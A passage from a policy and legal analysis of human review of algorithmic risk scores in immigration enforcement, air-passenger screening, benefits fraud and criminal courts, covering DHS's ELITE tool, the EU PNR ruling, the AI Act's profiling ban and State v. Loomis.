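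The department thus had 104 entries that it either called high-impact or had to presume were, and it exempted 49 of them, or 47%. FedScoop found that the stated reason for most of these exemptions was that the AI only supported a decision. The 47% share doesn't prove abuse, since the presumption covers broad categories that include some tools with minor jobs. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department classed 35 of its 86 law enforcement uses as high-impact. The department also kept some controversial tools in the high-impact class, including Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, and the Hurricane Score, which officers were free to disregard. It has therefore accepted in practice that an advisory score can be a principal basis for a decision.

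OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into compliance or stop using them. The department posted its revised inventory in July. FedScoop found that the department had raised only one use to high-impact, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine. It moved several others to a lower category. For the Consular Consolidated Database, which officers use when screening visa applications, the department said that the AI works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.

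It gave no explanation for its determination on Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, a Customs and Border Protection tool, and deleted the risk management information it had published in January. This appears to conflict with OMB's rule that agencies publish a justification for each such determination, unless another law prevented it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that the agency had given the least explanation for the determination that needed it most.

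Changing a tool's status can have the same effect as changing its label. ICE moved its licence plate tool back to "pilot", again without explanation, and removed the tool's risk management entries. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. But the department had reported that this tool became operational in September 2025. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

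### ELITE

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is the most disputed of the exempted systems. The software company Palantir supplies it to ICE, which has used it since June 2025. The news site 404 Media revealed how it works in January 2026, drawing on internal material and an official's testimony. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the app fills a map with potential deportation targets and opens a dossier on each one. It gets addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources.

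Each address has a confidence score from 0 to 100. According to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*, the score estimates how likely the person is to be at that address, and officers use it to decide whether to visit. A high score is not evidence that the person is deportable or dangerous. Officers can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood and retrieve everyone listed inside it.

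Suppose an officer outlines an area with 40 listed people, each with a score of 75. If the scores are well calibrated, about 30 will be at the listed address. At the other ten or so addresses, officers will find an empty home or somebody else's. Nobody outside the government can check the calibration because, as Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out, the public record contains no information on ELITE's accuracy.

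The US Department of Homeland Security presumed ELITE to be high-impact and then determined that it was not. In its inventory entry, the department argues that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format). It adds that officers review and validate the outputs, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. The only AI described in the entry is a set of commercial language models that extract addresses from criminal records and warrants.

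Critics have attacked both the label and the reasoning. The department's position is that the AI output isn't a principal basis for the decisions that have significant effects. Hendrix slightly misstates this by arguing that the department has in effect denied that a tool for choosing which neighbourhoods to raid has significant effects.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that a human reviewer's decision is never independent of the AI output, because the reviewer cannot unsee it and the system has already filtered the information it contains. If fully accepted, this argument would make almost any output that someone reads a principal basis for the decision, and the word "principal" would be redundant. OMB does recognise that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but it says this in a general account of risk, not in the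 definition of high-impact AI.

Her example of border surveillance towers is more persuasive. The towers alert agents when they detect what may be a person, and the department says they are not high-impact because they only give alerts. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where agents go. An agent can check an alert on arrival, but cannot review the people the tower missed or undo the decision to send a patrol.

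ELITE raises the same problem, and a court case in Oregon gives some evidence of how officers use it. In October 2025, ICE officers watched an apartment complex in Woodburn, a town with many farmworkers, and arrested a woman whom the court calls M-J-M-A-. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarises the testimony. Officers described ELITE as a map of people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by people who had since become citizens. An officer testified that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

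ELITE's role in the Woodburn arrests is less certain. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that the app flagged the neighbourhood. Biometric Update, which follows the judge's opinion more closely, reports that "intelligence" from the Portland field office sent the team there. An officer then called the site "target rich" because several vehicles had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. The officers followed a van after a licence plate search linked its owner to a target list, without first confirming who was driving. This shows weak checking in the field, but the unchecked lead came from the plate search, not from an address that ELITE had extracted.

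According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the judge granted a preliminary injunction in February 2026 because ICE appeared to be making warrantless arrests without first assessing whether each person was likely to escape. The injunction requires officers in Oregon to make that assessment before arresting someone without a warrant. The court did not rule on ELITE's classification. The government appealed in April.

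Whether the department's label is right depends partly on the decision in question. An address is not a legal reason to arrest or detain anyone, so the department's position is plausible for those decisions, provided that officers establish the person's identity, immigration status and risk of escape by other means. But an address is an obvious reason to send a team to a particular door, and a cluster of addresses is a reason to send several teams to one neighbourhood. OMB's test covers "actions" as well as decisions, and it includes significant effects on privacy and civil liberties. Pre-dawn surveillance of an apartment complex could well have such effects before anyone is arrested.

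The department's best reply is that OMB regulates AI functions, not whole information systems. If language models only copy addresses out of warrants, and ordinary software draws the map and assembles the dossiers, most of what makes ELITE powerful needs no label. But the department's own entry describes the output more broadly, as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", which officers sort into actionable and non-actionable ones. The entry also omits the confidence score, which is an important AI output if a trained model calculates it. If fixed rules calculate it, the memo may not cover the score.

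On the published evidence, human review is not a complete defence, because OMB rules it out as one. The department could succeed by arguing that the AI only extracts addresses, but it would have to show what share of ELITE's leads depend on those addresses, where the confidence score comes from and how often officers check an address against the original record. By the standard in Kupor's hiring memo, a note in each file citing the warrant or other source would help the department's case considerably.

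Little is known about the safeguards for ELITE, and what is known is not reassuring. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and that ICE let new recruits use it before they had passed background checks.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act may also require checks, regardless of how ELITE is labeled. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain that an agency running a "matching program" on people's records must notify those people and let them verify the information before it takes adverse action. The researchers found no sign that ICE had done so, but they couldn't establish that ELITE legally counts as a matching program.

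### What AI developers allow

Developers' terms of use can add a contractual requirement for human review. The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including law enforcement and migration, but set no standard for how thorough the review must be. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models for predictive policing or to make determinations in criminal justice, such as eligibility for parole. Even under the parole rule, it is arguable whether advice that a parole board nearly always follows counts as a determination.

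It is not clear that either policy applies to ELITE. The department names Palantir as the vendor and describes the language models only as "commercially available".

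## Analyst review of flagged people

EU law on air passenger data is much more specific about human review than the AI developers' policies. It requires an analyst to check every flag before the police or border guards receive it, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what the analyst must look for and record.

### From a booking to a border check

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, contact details, payment method, baggage and the names of people on the same booking. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in the country of arrival or departure. The unit may use them only against terrorism and serious crime. According to the European Commission's review of the directive (2020), the records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives the authorities more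 time to prepare than the passport data that airlines collect at check-in.

Software first compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", which are search rules based on past investigations and intelligence. A rule might pick out passengers who bought a last-minute ticket in cash for a route that drug traffickers often use. The software flags any record that fits a database entry or a rule, and the directive calls this flag a "positive match".

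An analyst at the unit must then review the match "by non-automated means" and either discard it or send it to a competent authority, usually the police or customs. That authority decides for itself whether to question, search or arrest the passenger. It must not base a decision that seriously affects the passenger on the automated result alone.

Database matches and rule matches need different kinds of review. If the software matches a name on a watchlist, the analyst has to establish whether the passenger is the person listed, and a date of birth or passport number will often settle it. If a rule flags a passenger for paying cash, the payment is not in doubt, but the analyst has to judge whether his behaviour is suspicious enough to justify action, and nothing in the booking can settle that. Reviewing a rule match therefore resembles reviewing a risk score much more than checking a name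 does.

The European Commission describes a case in which the criteria suggested that a passenger might be travelling to a terrorist training camp. This gave the analyst a reason to examine the passenger's travel history more closely. The history made the suspicion much stronger because it showed many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to hide the final destination. The authorities later confirmed that the passenger was involved in a violent extremist organisation.

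### How many flags analysts reject

In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the directive in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*. It observed that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five out of six automated matches incorrect. The Court took this from the Commission's review, which gives the share of all passengers whom the software flagged and the share whose data the analysts passed on.

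The German government has published newer figures in answers to parliamentary questions. The table uses two of these answers, the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The German rates count a frequent flyer once for each trip.

| Place and year | Flags per 100,000 passengers | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
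|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 250 | 40 | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 590 | 110 | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 139 | 59 | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 140 | 57 | 41% |

Analysts thus rejected 84% of flags in 2018 and 81% in 2019. The Court's figure of five out of six (83%) fits the 2018 rate but slightly overstates the 2019 rate.

German analysts pass on more than twice as large a share, but that does not prove that Germany has better software or less careful analysts. Germany now combines repeated matches for the same passenger and flight into one case, whereas it used to count each match separately. The Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* lists 383,778 matches for 2023 and 68,856 cases passed on. Dividing the cases by the matches gives 18%, which is too low because one case can contain several matches.

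The German figures also provide very little evidence of how analysts handle predictions. Only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025 (1.9%) came from rules about travel patterns, and the government did not report how many of these the analysts passed on. The rest came from databases. Of the 100,406 cases that analysts passed on, 76,204 concerned alerts for objects. The published rejection rates therefore mostly reflect how analysts check identities and documents, and analysts could be very good at that but poor at judging suspicious travel.

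An analyst's approval does not prove that a flag was right, either. In 2025 German analysts passed on about 24,200 cases that did not concern objects. In 12,819 of them, slightly more than half, officers found the passenger, confirmed the identity and acted on the alert. The alert was for an arrest in 1,556 of those cases, while in many others it was only for a check or to establish the person's whereabouts. Some of the cases without a confirmed encounter may have been correct matches for people who never boarded. The members of parliament who asked for the figures pointed out that the system also holds data on people who book a flight and don't take it.

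Analysts need to know how these cases ended in order to improve. But the European Commission found that authorities in some countries gave their Passenger Information Units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. In one country, the authorities believed they had no legal basis for reporting back on individual cases. Without feedback, an analyst can keep passing on the same kind of bad match for years.

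### What a reviewer has to add

In the earlier border example, with 100 genuine targets among 100,000 travellers, the system correctly flagged 80 people and wrongly flagged 999. The table adds three reviewers to this example.

| Reviewer | Correct flags left | False flags left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Keeps 90% of correct flags and clears 90% of false ones | 72 | 100 | 42% |
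| Passes 95% of all flags | 76 | 949 | 7.4% |
| Clears five out of six flags at random | 13 | 167 | 7.4% |

With careful review, an officer who receives one of the remaining 172 names has about a two-in-five chance of stopping the right person, which is a large improvement. But the reviewer also wrongly clears eight genuine targets. The software had already missed 20, so the whole process finds 72 of the 100 targets instead of 80.

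The reviewer who passes 95% of all flags adds only delay. The random reviewer is more worrying because he would look diligent in official statistics. He rejects five out of six flags, the rate the Court cited for the whole EU. He passes on 180 names, almost as many as the careful reviewer, but only 13 of them are right. An agency therefore needs to know whether its analysts reject the right flags, because the number they reject does not show that the review works.

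This can be put as a formula. Let *k* be the share of correct flags that the reviewer keeps and *f* the share of false flags that he keeps. Then

odds that a flag is right after review = odds before review × (*k* ÷ *f*)

The odds before review are 80 to 999, or 0.08. For the careful reviewer, *k* ÷ *f* is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which raises the odds to 0.72, a probability of 42%. The other two reviewers treat correct and false flags alike, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. For half of the flags to be correct after review, a reviewer would need a ratio of about 12.5.

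Careful review also takes time. At 20 minutes a flag, 1,079 flags take about 360 hours. If all the travellers arrive on one day, the agency needs 45 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If it has only ten, each flag gets less than four and a half minutes. An analyst may be able to compare two passport numbers in that time, but is unlikely to make much sense of somebody's travel history.

Germany's unit appears to have more time per case than that. It had 100 staff in June 2026, according to the Bundestag document. Reviewing all 247,042 of its 2025 cases at 20 minutes each would take about 82,000 hours, or the working time of roughly 51 people at 1,600 hours a year. The staff have other work, including more than 7,000 requests in 2025 to search stored passenger data, but 20 minutes a case is possible. The government did not publish the actual time per case.

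An agency can also reduce the workload by improving its rules. If the border system's specificity rose from 99% to 99.9% and its sensitivity stayed at 80%, the system would produce about 100 false flags instead of 999. The agency would then have 180 flags to review, 44% of them correct, and the review would take 60 hours. A stricter rule usually misses more targets, so the agency would have to compare those additional misses with the eight targets that the careful reviewer clears by mistake.

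### What the Court requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the automated screening, but only on a narrow reading of the directive. It accepted that a system with so many false positives could still help fight terrorism and serious crime, but held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows. A unit with a poor review process therefore has a legal problem even if its software works as intended.

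Analysts may forward a match only if their review finds something that can support a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. They must also withhold a match if they have reason to believe the processing led to a discriminatory result. This review is stricter than checking whether the software applied its rule correctly, because a passenger may fit a rule perfectly and still give the analyst no reason for suspicion.

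Member states must ensure that each unit has clear and objective review criteria, so that its analysts handle similar matches in the same way. The search rules must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. For example, if a rule flags people who take long, expensive routes, good review criteria would require the analyst to look for innocent explanations, such as a cheaper direct flight that was already full when the passenger booked.

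The unit must document all its processing, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. Its data protection officer must have access to the search rules and databases. When the police or customs receive a match, they must consider the analyst's finding and prefer it to the automated result if the two conflict.

The Court did not say how many false positives would make a system disproportionate, as a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out. It is also unclear whether the 42% in the border example would be enough for reasonable suspicion, which depends on the evidence about the individual passenger. An average for 172 people cannot show that the evidence against each of them is adequate.

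A passenger who wants to challenge a decision must be able to understand how the search rules, the software and the review criteria work, but the authorities do not have to disclose the rules during the administrative procedure. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the rules and how the software applies them. The passenger must also be able to examine this material, unless state security is at risk.

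These rights are of little use to someone who thinks customs searched his suitcase by chance. The Verfassungsblog commentary argues that the judgment implies a duty to notify people once an analyst has confirmed a match, although neither the directive nor most national laws expressly included one at the time. Another commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, also finds a notification requirement in the judgment. Telling a suspect immediately could ruin an investigation, so a workable duty would probably have to allow some delay.

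Germany responded to the judgment by training the analysts who verify matches, according to the Bundestag document from 2024. German law also requires the unit to review its search patterns at least every six months. In October 2025 it had 83 active patterns, and the oldest had been running for 1,393 days, according to the Bundestag document from that month. A pattern may still be useful after that long, but the Court requires these reviews to use experience to reduce false positives, which is difficult without a count of how often each pattern's matches are correct.

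### The limit on self-learning models

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, the analyst can't review the reasons for it and the passenger can't challenge them.

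The judgment does not clearly ban every use of machine learning. Developers could train a model on old cases, fix its weights and have officials approve it before use. The literal wording of the ban does not cover such a model, because it would not change itself. With five inputs and known weights, an analyst can see that a cash payment and a late booking produced the flag. But the Court's objection to opacity still applies if the model combines hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can trace.

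### Dutch childcare benefits

The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. Staff then manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the office had discriminated by using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. An official who saw only that a file was high-risk could not tell that nationality had raised the score, and so had no chance to object.

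The missing reasons also made it harder to clear a family. An analyst who knows that a family was flagged for an implausible number of childcare hours can check the hours and close the file. Without the reason, the analyst has to search the whole application for something wrong, and the childcare benefit rules were so complicated that many honest parents made mistakes. If analysts treat any mistake as confirmation of fraud, they will uphold most of the false flags.

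For years the tax administration demanded repayment of the full benefit even for small errors, so some families had to pay back tens of thousands of euros. The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also found families through fraud investigations into whole childcare agencies, and they applied the harsh repayment policy no matter how they had selected a file. Better explanations of the scores would not have changed that policy, but they would have given reviewers a chance to notice the discrimination.

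The Dutch authority later drafted guidance on meaningful human intervention and put it out for consultation in 2025. The draft says intervention must be more than symbolic and warns that time pressure or an unclear computer interface can affect the outcome. The benefits case also suggests that, before introducing a model, an agency can test whether a reviewer given a wrongly flagged file has enough information on the screen to clear it.

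### Manual processing in ETIAS

The EU plans to use a similar combination of automated screening and human review for visitors who don't need a visa. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require them to get permission before travelling to 30 European countries. Applicants will have to answer questions on topics including their education, occupation, criminal convictions and travel to conflict zones, according to *ETIAS*, a page on the Austrian tourist service's website, Austria.info.

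Under Regulation 2018/1240, which created the system, software will compare each application with security and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. The indicators can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If the software finds no match, it will issue the authorisation without human involvement. Otherwise, a central unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, will check whether the data match the applicant. The unit will clear false matches and send the others to a national unit for manual processing.

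The regulation thus gives the identity check and the risk assessment to different offices. A national unit may never refuse someone automatically because of a match with the risk indicators, and must assess each such case individually. However, it must refuse the application if a database match shows that the applicant is the subject of an alert refusing entry or is using a passport listed as stolen. In those cases, the human check can correct a mistaken identity, but it cannot prevent a refusal if the match is correct.

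A national ETIAS unit issues or refuses the authorisation itself, whereas a PNR analyst passes a match to another authority for a decision. Refused ETIAS applicants know they have been refused and have a right of appeal, while many air passengers don't know that an analyst has reviewed their records.

The reviewers should also have more time and information. Most applicants will get an answer within minutes and the rest within four days, but Austria.info explains that the unit can take up to 14 more days if it asks for further information, or up to 30 if it invites the applicant to an interview. An applicant with an unusual work history could explain it before the unit decides. Even with the longer deadlines, a national unit with too few staff could still spend only a couple of minutes on each file.

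None of this has been tried on real applicants, because ETIAS is not yet operating. The EU postponed the launch again in August 2026. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) links the uncertain date partly to technical problems and long queues at the separate Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings. In October, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told member states that ETIAS would start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*, but the Commission has not set a date. According to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, Poland expects a launch between April and June.

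## Corroboration from outside the model

An analyst who sees only a flag and the records behind it has little to check the flag against. Many laws and agency policies therefore require corroboration, meaning supporting evidence that does not come from the model or the data it used. In practice, most require only that some other evidence exist, not that it be independent of the flag, although its value depends largely on that independence.

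### Counting evidence once

In the border example, the odds that an unreviewed flag is right are 80 to 999, or a 7.4% chance. New evidence changes these odds the same way an analyst's review does. The officer multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct flags where that evidence appears divided by the share of wrong flags where it appears.

Suppose an X-ray shows something odd in the suitcase lining of 60% of the flagged targets and 3% of the wrongly flagged travellers, making the finding 20 times as likely for a target. It would then occur for 48 of the 80 targets and about 30 of the 999 others, so a flagged traveller with this finding has a 62% chance of being a target. A clean X-ray lowers the chance to 3.2%, because only 32 of the remaining 1,001 travellers are targets.

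Now suppose the officer looks at the booking instead and sees that the traveller paid cash. If the system flags only people who paid cash, all 1,079 flagged travellers did so, including the innocent ones. The ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that this traveller is a smuggler stays at 7.4%, although smugglers may well pay cash 20 times as often as other travellers. An officer who multiplies the odds by 20 has counted the payment twice, and will think he has probably found a smuggler when the odds are more than twelve to one against it.

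Most evidence falls somewhere between the X-ray and the cash. The shares in this table are invented.

| What the officer adds | Correct flags that show it | Wrong flags that show it | Ratio | Chance the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment, which every flag requires | 100% | 100% | 1 | 7.4% |
| Cash payment, one of several things the model counts | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 8.7% |
| Nervousness, noted by an officer who knows about the flag | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 11% |
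| Nervousness, noted by an officer who does not know | 60% | 10% | 6 | 32% |
| Odd X-ray | 60% | 3% | 20 | 62% |

A second source is independent if the model's mistakes don't make the source more likely to be mistaken too. A good independent source will still often agree with the model, since both should point to real smugglers. But an officer who expects a smuggler because of the model's score may mistake an innocent traveller's tiredness for nervousness.

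Two records can also share an error without anyone noticing. The 21-year-old shoplifter described earlier got a new-arrest score of 5 because a database still listed a dismissed charge as pending. A judge who checks the score against the shoplifter's criminal record will find the same outdated entry and feel reassured. A call to the court that dismissed the charge would reveal the mistake.

An officer can also manufacture support by searching until something turns up. Suppose there are ten independent indicators, each present in 20% of targets and 10% of innocent travellers. If the officer chooses one in advance and finds it, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the chance that the traveller is a target rises to 14%. If the officer checks all ten and counts any hit as corroboration, the chance rises only to about 10%, because 89% of targets and 65% of innocent travellers will show at least one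 indicator.

A border flag concerns something that is already true or false, so an officer can settle it by opening the suitcase. A judge has no such test for an offence that a defendant may commit next month, and can only find facts that change its probability, such as a one-way ticket in the defendant's name. But courts can start from a higher probability. The court flags in the earlier example were right 33% of the time, so a fact that is 3.2 times as likely to be found with a true positive as with a false positive is enough to raise that to 62%.

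### The EU ban on profile-only predictions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

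Recital 42, an explanatory passage in the Act, bases this rule on the principle that authorities should judge people on what they have actually done. It lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that should not be enough for such a judgment. Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, so nearly every individual risk score involves it. Whether a tool is legal therefore depends mostly on whether the assessment is based "solely" on profiling.

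The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, state that an additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. Already established facts are the clearest example, and a reasonable suspicion against the person will normally rest on such facts.

The Commission expects the ban to cover a system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban probably also covers a police tool that scores children partly on the risk levels of their siblings and friends. In an example of permitted use, police have verified that two suspects used dark-web chat groups to discuss buying guns. Software then combines number plate records with predictions of where crime may occur. The police had grounds for suspicion before they used the software.

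Another permitted example is harder to reconcile with the text. A judge at a detention hearing uses a tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment to help assess whether the accused will reoffend or abscond. The Commission names no verifiable facts in this example beyond the accusation. Strong evidence that a man committed a robbery is much weaker evidence that he will commit another, and the tool's estimate of that risk could still come entirely from his profile.

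The exemption does not guarantee statistical independence either. A developer could add past convictions to a model and argue that its assessment is no longer based solely on profiling. A reviewer who then cited the same convictions in support of the score would add no new evidence, because the model had used them to produce it. The word "already" does help, because the flag cannot have influenced facts that police gathered before it.

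The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts". According to the Forum, authorities had announced no enforcement action over any practice the Act prohibits a year after the ban took effect, so the term remains largely untested.

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) does not cover predictions of administrative offences, or predictions about places unless the system uses a place's risk to profile a person. A score that predicts absconding from immigration supervision may therefore fall outside the ban if absconding is not a crime. The European Commission suggests that the separate ban on social scoring could apply to a system that monitors migrants in a refugee camp over time to judge whether they might abscond.

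Systems that are exempt from the ban because they support a fact-based assessment count as high-risk if they are meant for law enforcement. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, reviewers will need training and authority, and they should ensure that any prediction rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

### Independent support in *Loomis*

American courts have addressed the problem by examining the decision instead of the software. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high-risk in every area. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process.

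In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. They must also explain the other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". Reports to the judge must carry warnings, including that scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.

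"Independently" here means that the other factors would justify the sentence without the score, though they may overlap with it. COMPAS counts criminal history, so a judge who cites a long criminal record and a high COMPAS score has partly cited the record twice. That would satisfy *Loomis* as long as the record and the offence were enough to justify the sentence.

The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and that the score had corroborated the court's own findings. The Supreme Court accepted this. A judge can sincerely believe this and be mistaken, but that possibility mattered less here because Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

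The rule is much less useful in a close case. Suppose the offence and the defendant's history could justify either probation or a year in prison, and the judge chooses prison because of a high score. The score has then decided the outcome, which *Loomis* forbids. But the judge can write truthful reasons that support a year in prison without the score, and an appeal court could not tell from those reasons that the score was decisive.

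The Wisconsin Supreme Court's chief justice, Patience Roggensack, wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. It is unclear how a judge should use a score that he may consider but not rely on. The majority's list of proper uses is more practical, and includes identifying low-risk people who could avoid prison and setting conditions of supervision, such as drug testing or how often someone must report.

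### Bans on using a score alone

Illinois law sets a similar limit on pretrial detention. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *725 ILCS 5/110-6.1*, risk assessment tools "may not be used as the sole basis to deny pretrial release", and no single factor may be the only reason for detention. Because both limits apply only to detention, a low score can count more towards release than a high score can count against it, though every decision must still be individualised.

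A judge can easily, if only formally, satisfy a ban on using a risk score as the sole basis for detention by citing the charge as well. Other parts of the Illinois statute are more demanding. The prosecution must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed a listed offence, that he threatens somebody's safety or would wilfully flee, and that no conditions of release would be enough. The finding of a threat must rest on "the specific articulable facts of the case", and the judge must give written reasons.

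Those requirements would protect defendants even without the ban on relying solely on a tool. A score calculated from other people's records is hard to describe as a specific fact of the case, unlike a threat the defendant sent to a witness. However, the statute also lets judges consider criminal history, which is already part of the PSA score.

The Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), as the legislature first approved it, barred any decision on detention, sentencing, parole and similar matters made "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill and recommended that it require human oversight, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The final text, in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), bars only decisions made "without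 the involvement of a human decision-maker".

The change removed the one sentence that required a basis beyond the score. A judge who signed whatever the software recommended would have broken the original rule but would arguably comply with the current one. The law covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that produces predictions, so it applies even to software that adds up points in a simple table. Defendants can challenge the use of a prediction only through objections that other law already permits.

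### Scores and anonymous tips

Police have long received unexplained accusations from sources they cannot question. The US Supreme Court's rules on anonymous tips are therefore a natural model for handling risk scores, although neither of the two leading cases involved software.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. According to the letter, the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down a few days later to bring back the car, loaded with drugs. Police watched the husband fly to Florida and start driving north the next morning. The Court held that the tip and the surveillance together justified a search warrant, even though the police had seen nothing illegal.

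In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man matching the description, saw nothing suspicious and searched him anyway. They found a gun, but the Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because the caller's accurate description of the man gave police no reason to believe the accusation against him.

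The odds formula explains the difference fairly well. Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described the shirt, whether or not its wearer had a gun, so confirming that detail gave a ratio close to 1. Few people could have predicted the couple's odd travel plans without inside knowledge, and someone with that knowledge might also know about the drugs.

The case for treating a score like a tip starts with *J.L.* Under its reasoning, an officer who checks a flagged man's name, age and address has confirmed whom the score is about, but not whether he is dangerous. Confirming the model's inputs shows only that the score was calculated from accurate data. In *Gates*, the details that police confirmed made the informant's other claims more credible because they suggested inside knowledge of the suspects' plans. A risk score is not based on such knowledge.

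Part of the Court's concern in *J.L.* was that an anonymous caller can lie out of spite and disappear. That concern does not apply to a regression, which researchers can also test on thousands of past cases. A better comparison may be the drug-detection dog in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Nobody can ask a dog for its reasons, but the Court held that satisfactory training or certification can allow its alert to justify a search, provided that the defendant can challenge the evidence of its reliability.

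That argument would be stronger if the test results were better. The PSA's violence flag was right for about one in eight of the people who received it in New Mexico, and the hypothetical border flag is right even less often. Also, a dog reacts to a smell that is there now, while a risk score concerns something that may never happen. A good validation record is a reason to look into a flag sooner and may reduce how much further evidence police need. But a stop or search should depend on what the particular person has done, and a validation record provides no information about that.

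### Hidden overlap in the Hurricane Score

ICE's Hurricane Score shows how a reviewer can consult several sources and still count the same information twice. The agency introduced the score in February 2019 and has since retired it. FedScoop reported no official reason for the retirement, though one outside researcher guessed that the score had not helped officers as intended.

While the score was in use, a US Department of Homeland Security spokesperson said that the department did not use AI outputs "as the sole basis for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits" (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*). In its inventory, the department acknowledged that false positives could lead to stricter supervision if officers relied primarily on the score, but said that officers guarded against this by using it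 as one of many factors.

That protection depends on what the other factors were. The model's inputs included the number of violations, time in the supervision programme and possession of a travel document, according to the department's letter, and sex and age, according to the inventory. An officer who saw a high score and then found several violations in the file had not found a second reason for concern, because the score already reflected them.

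Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, describes a more troubling input, the level of monitoring a participant had already received. She writes that more intensive supervision made a high score more likely, and that the high score could then justify still more supervision. The inventory mentions "case management details" among the inputs, which is consistent with her account but too vague to confirm it.

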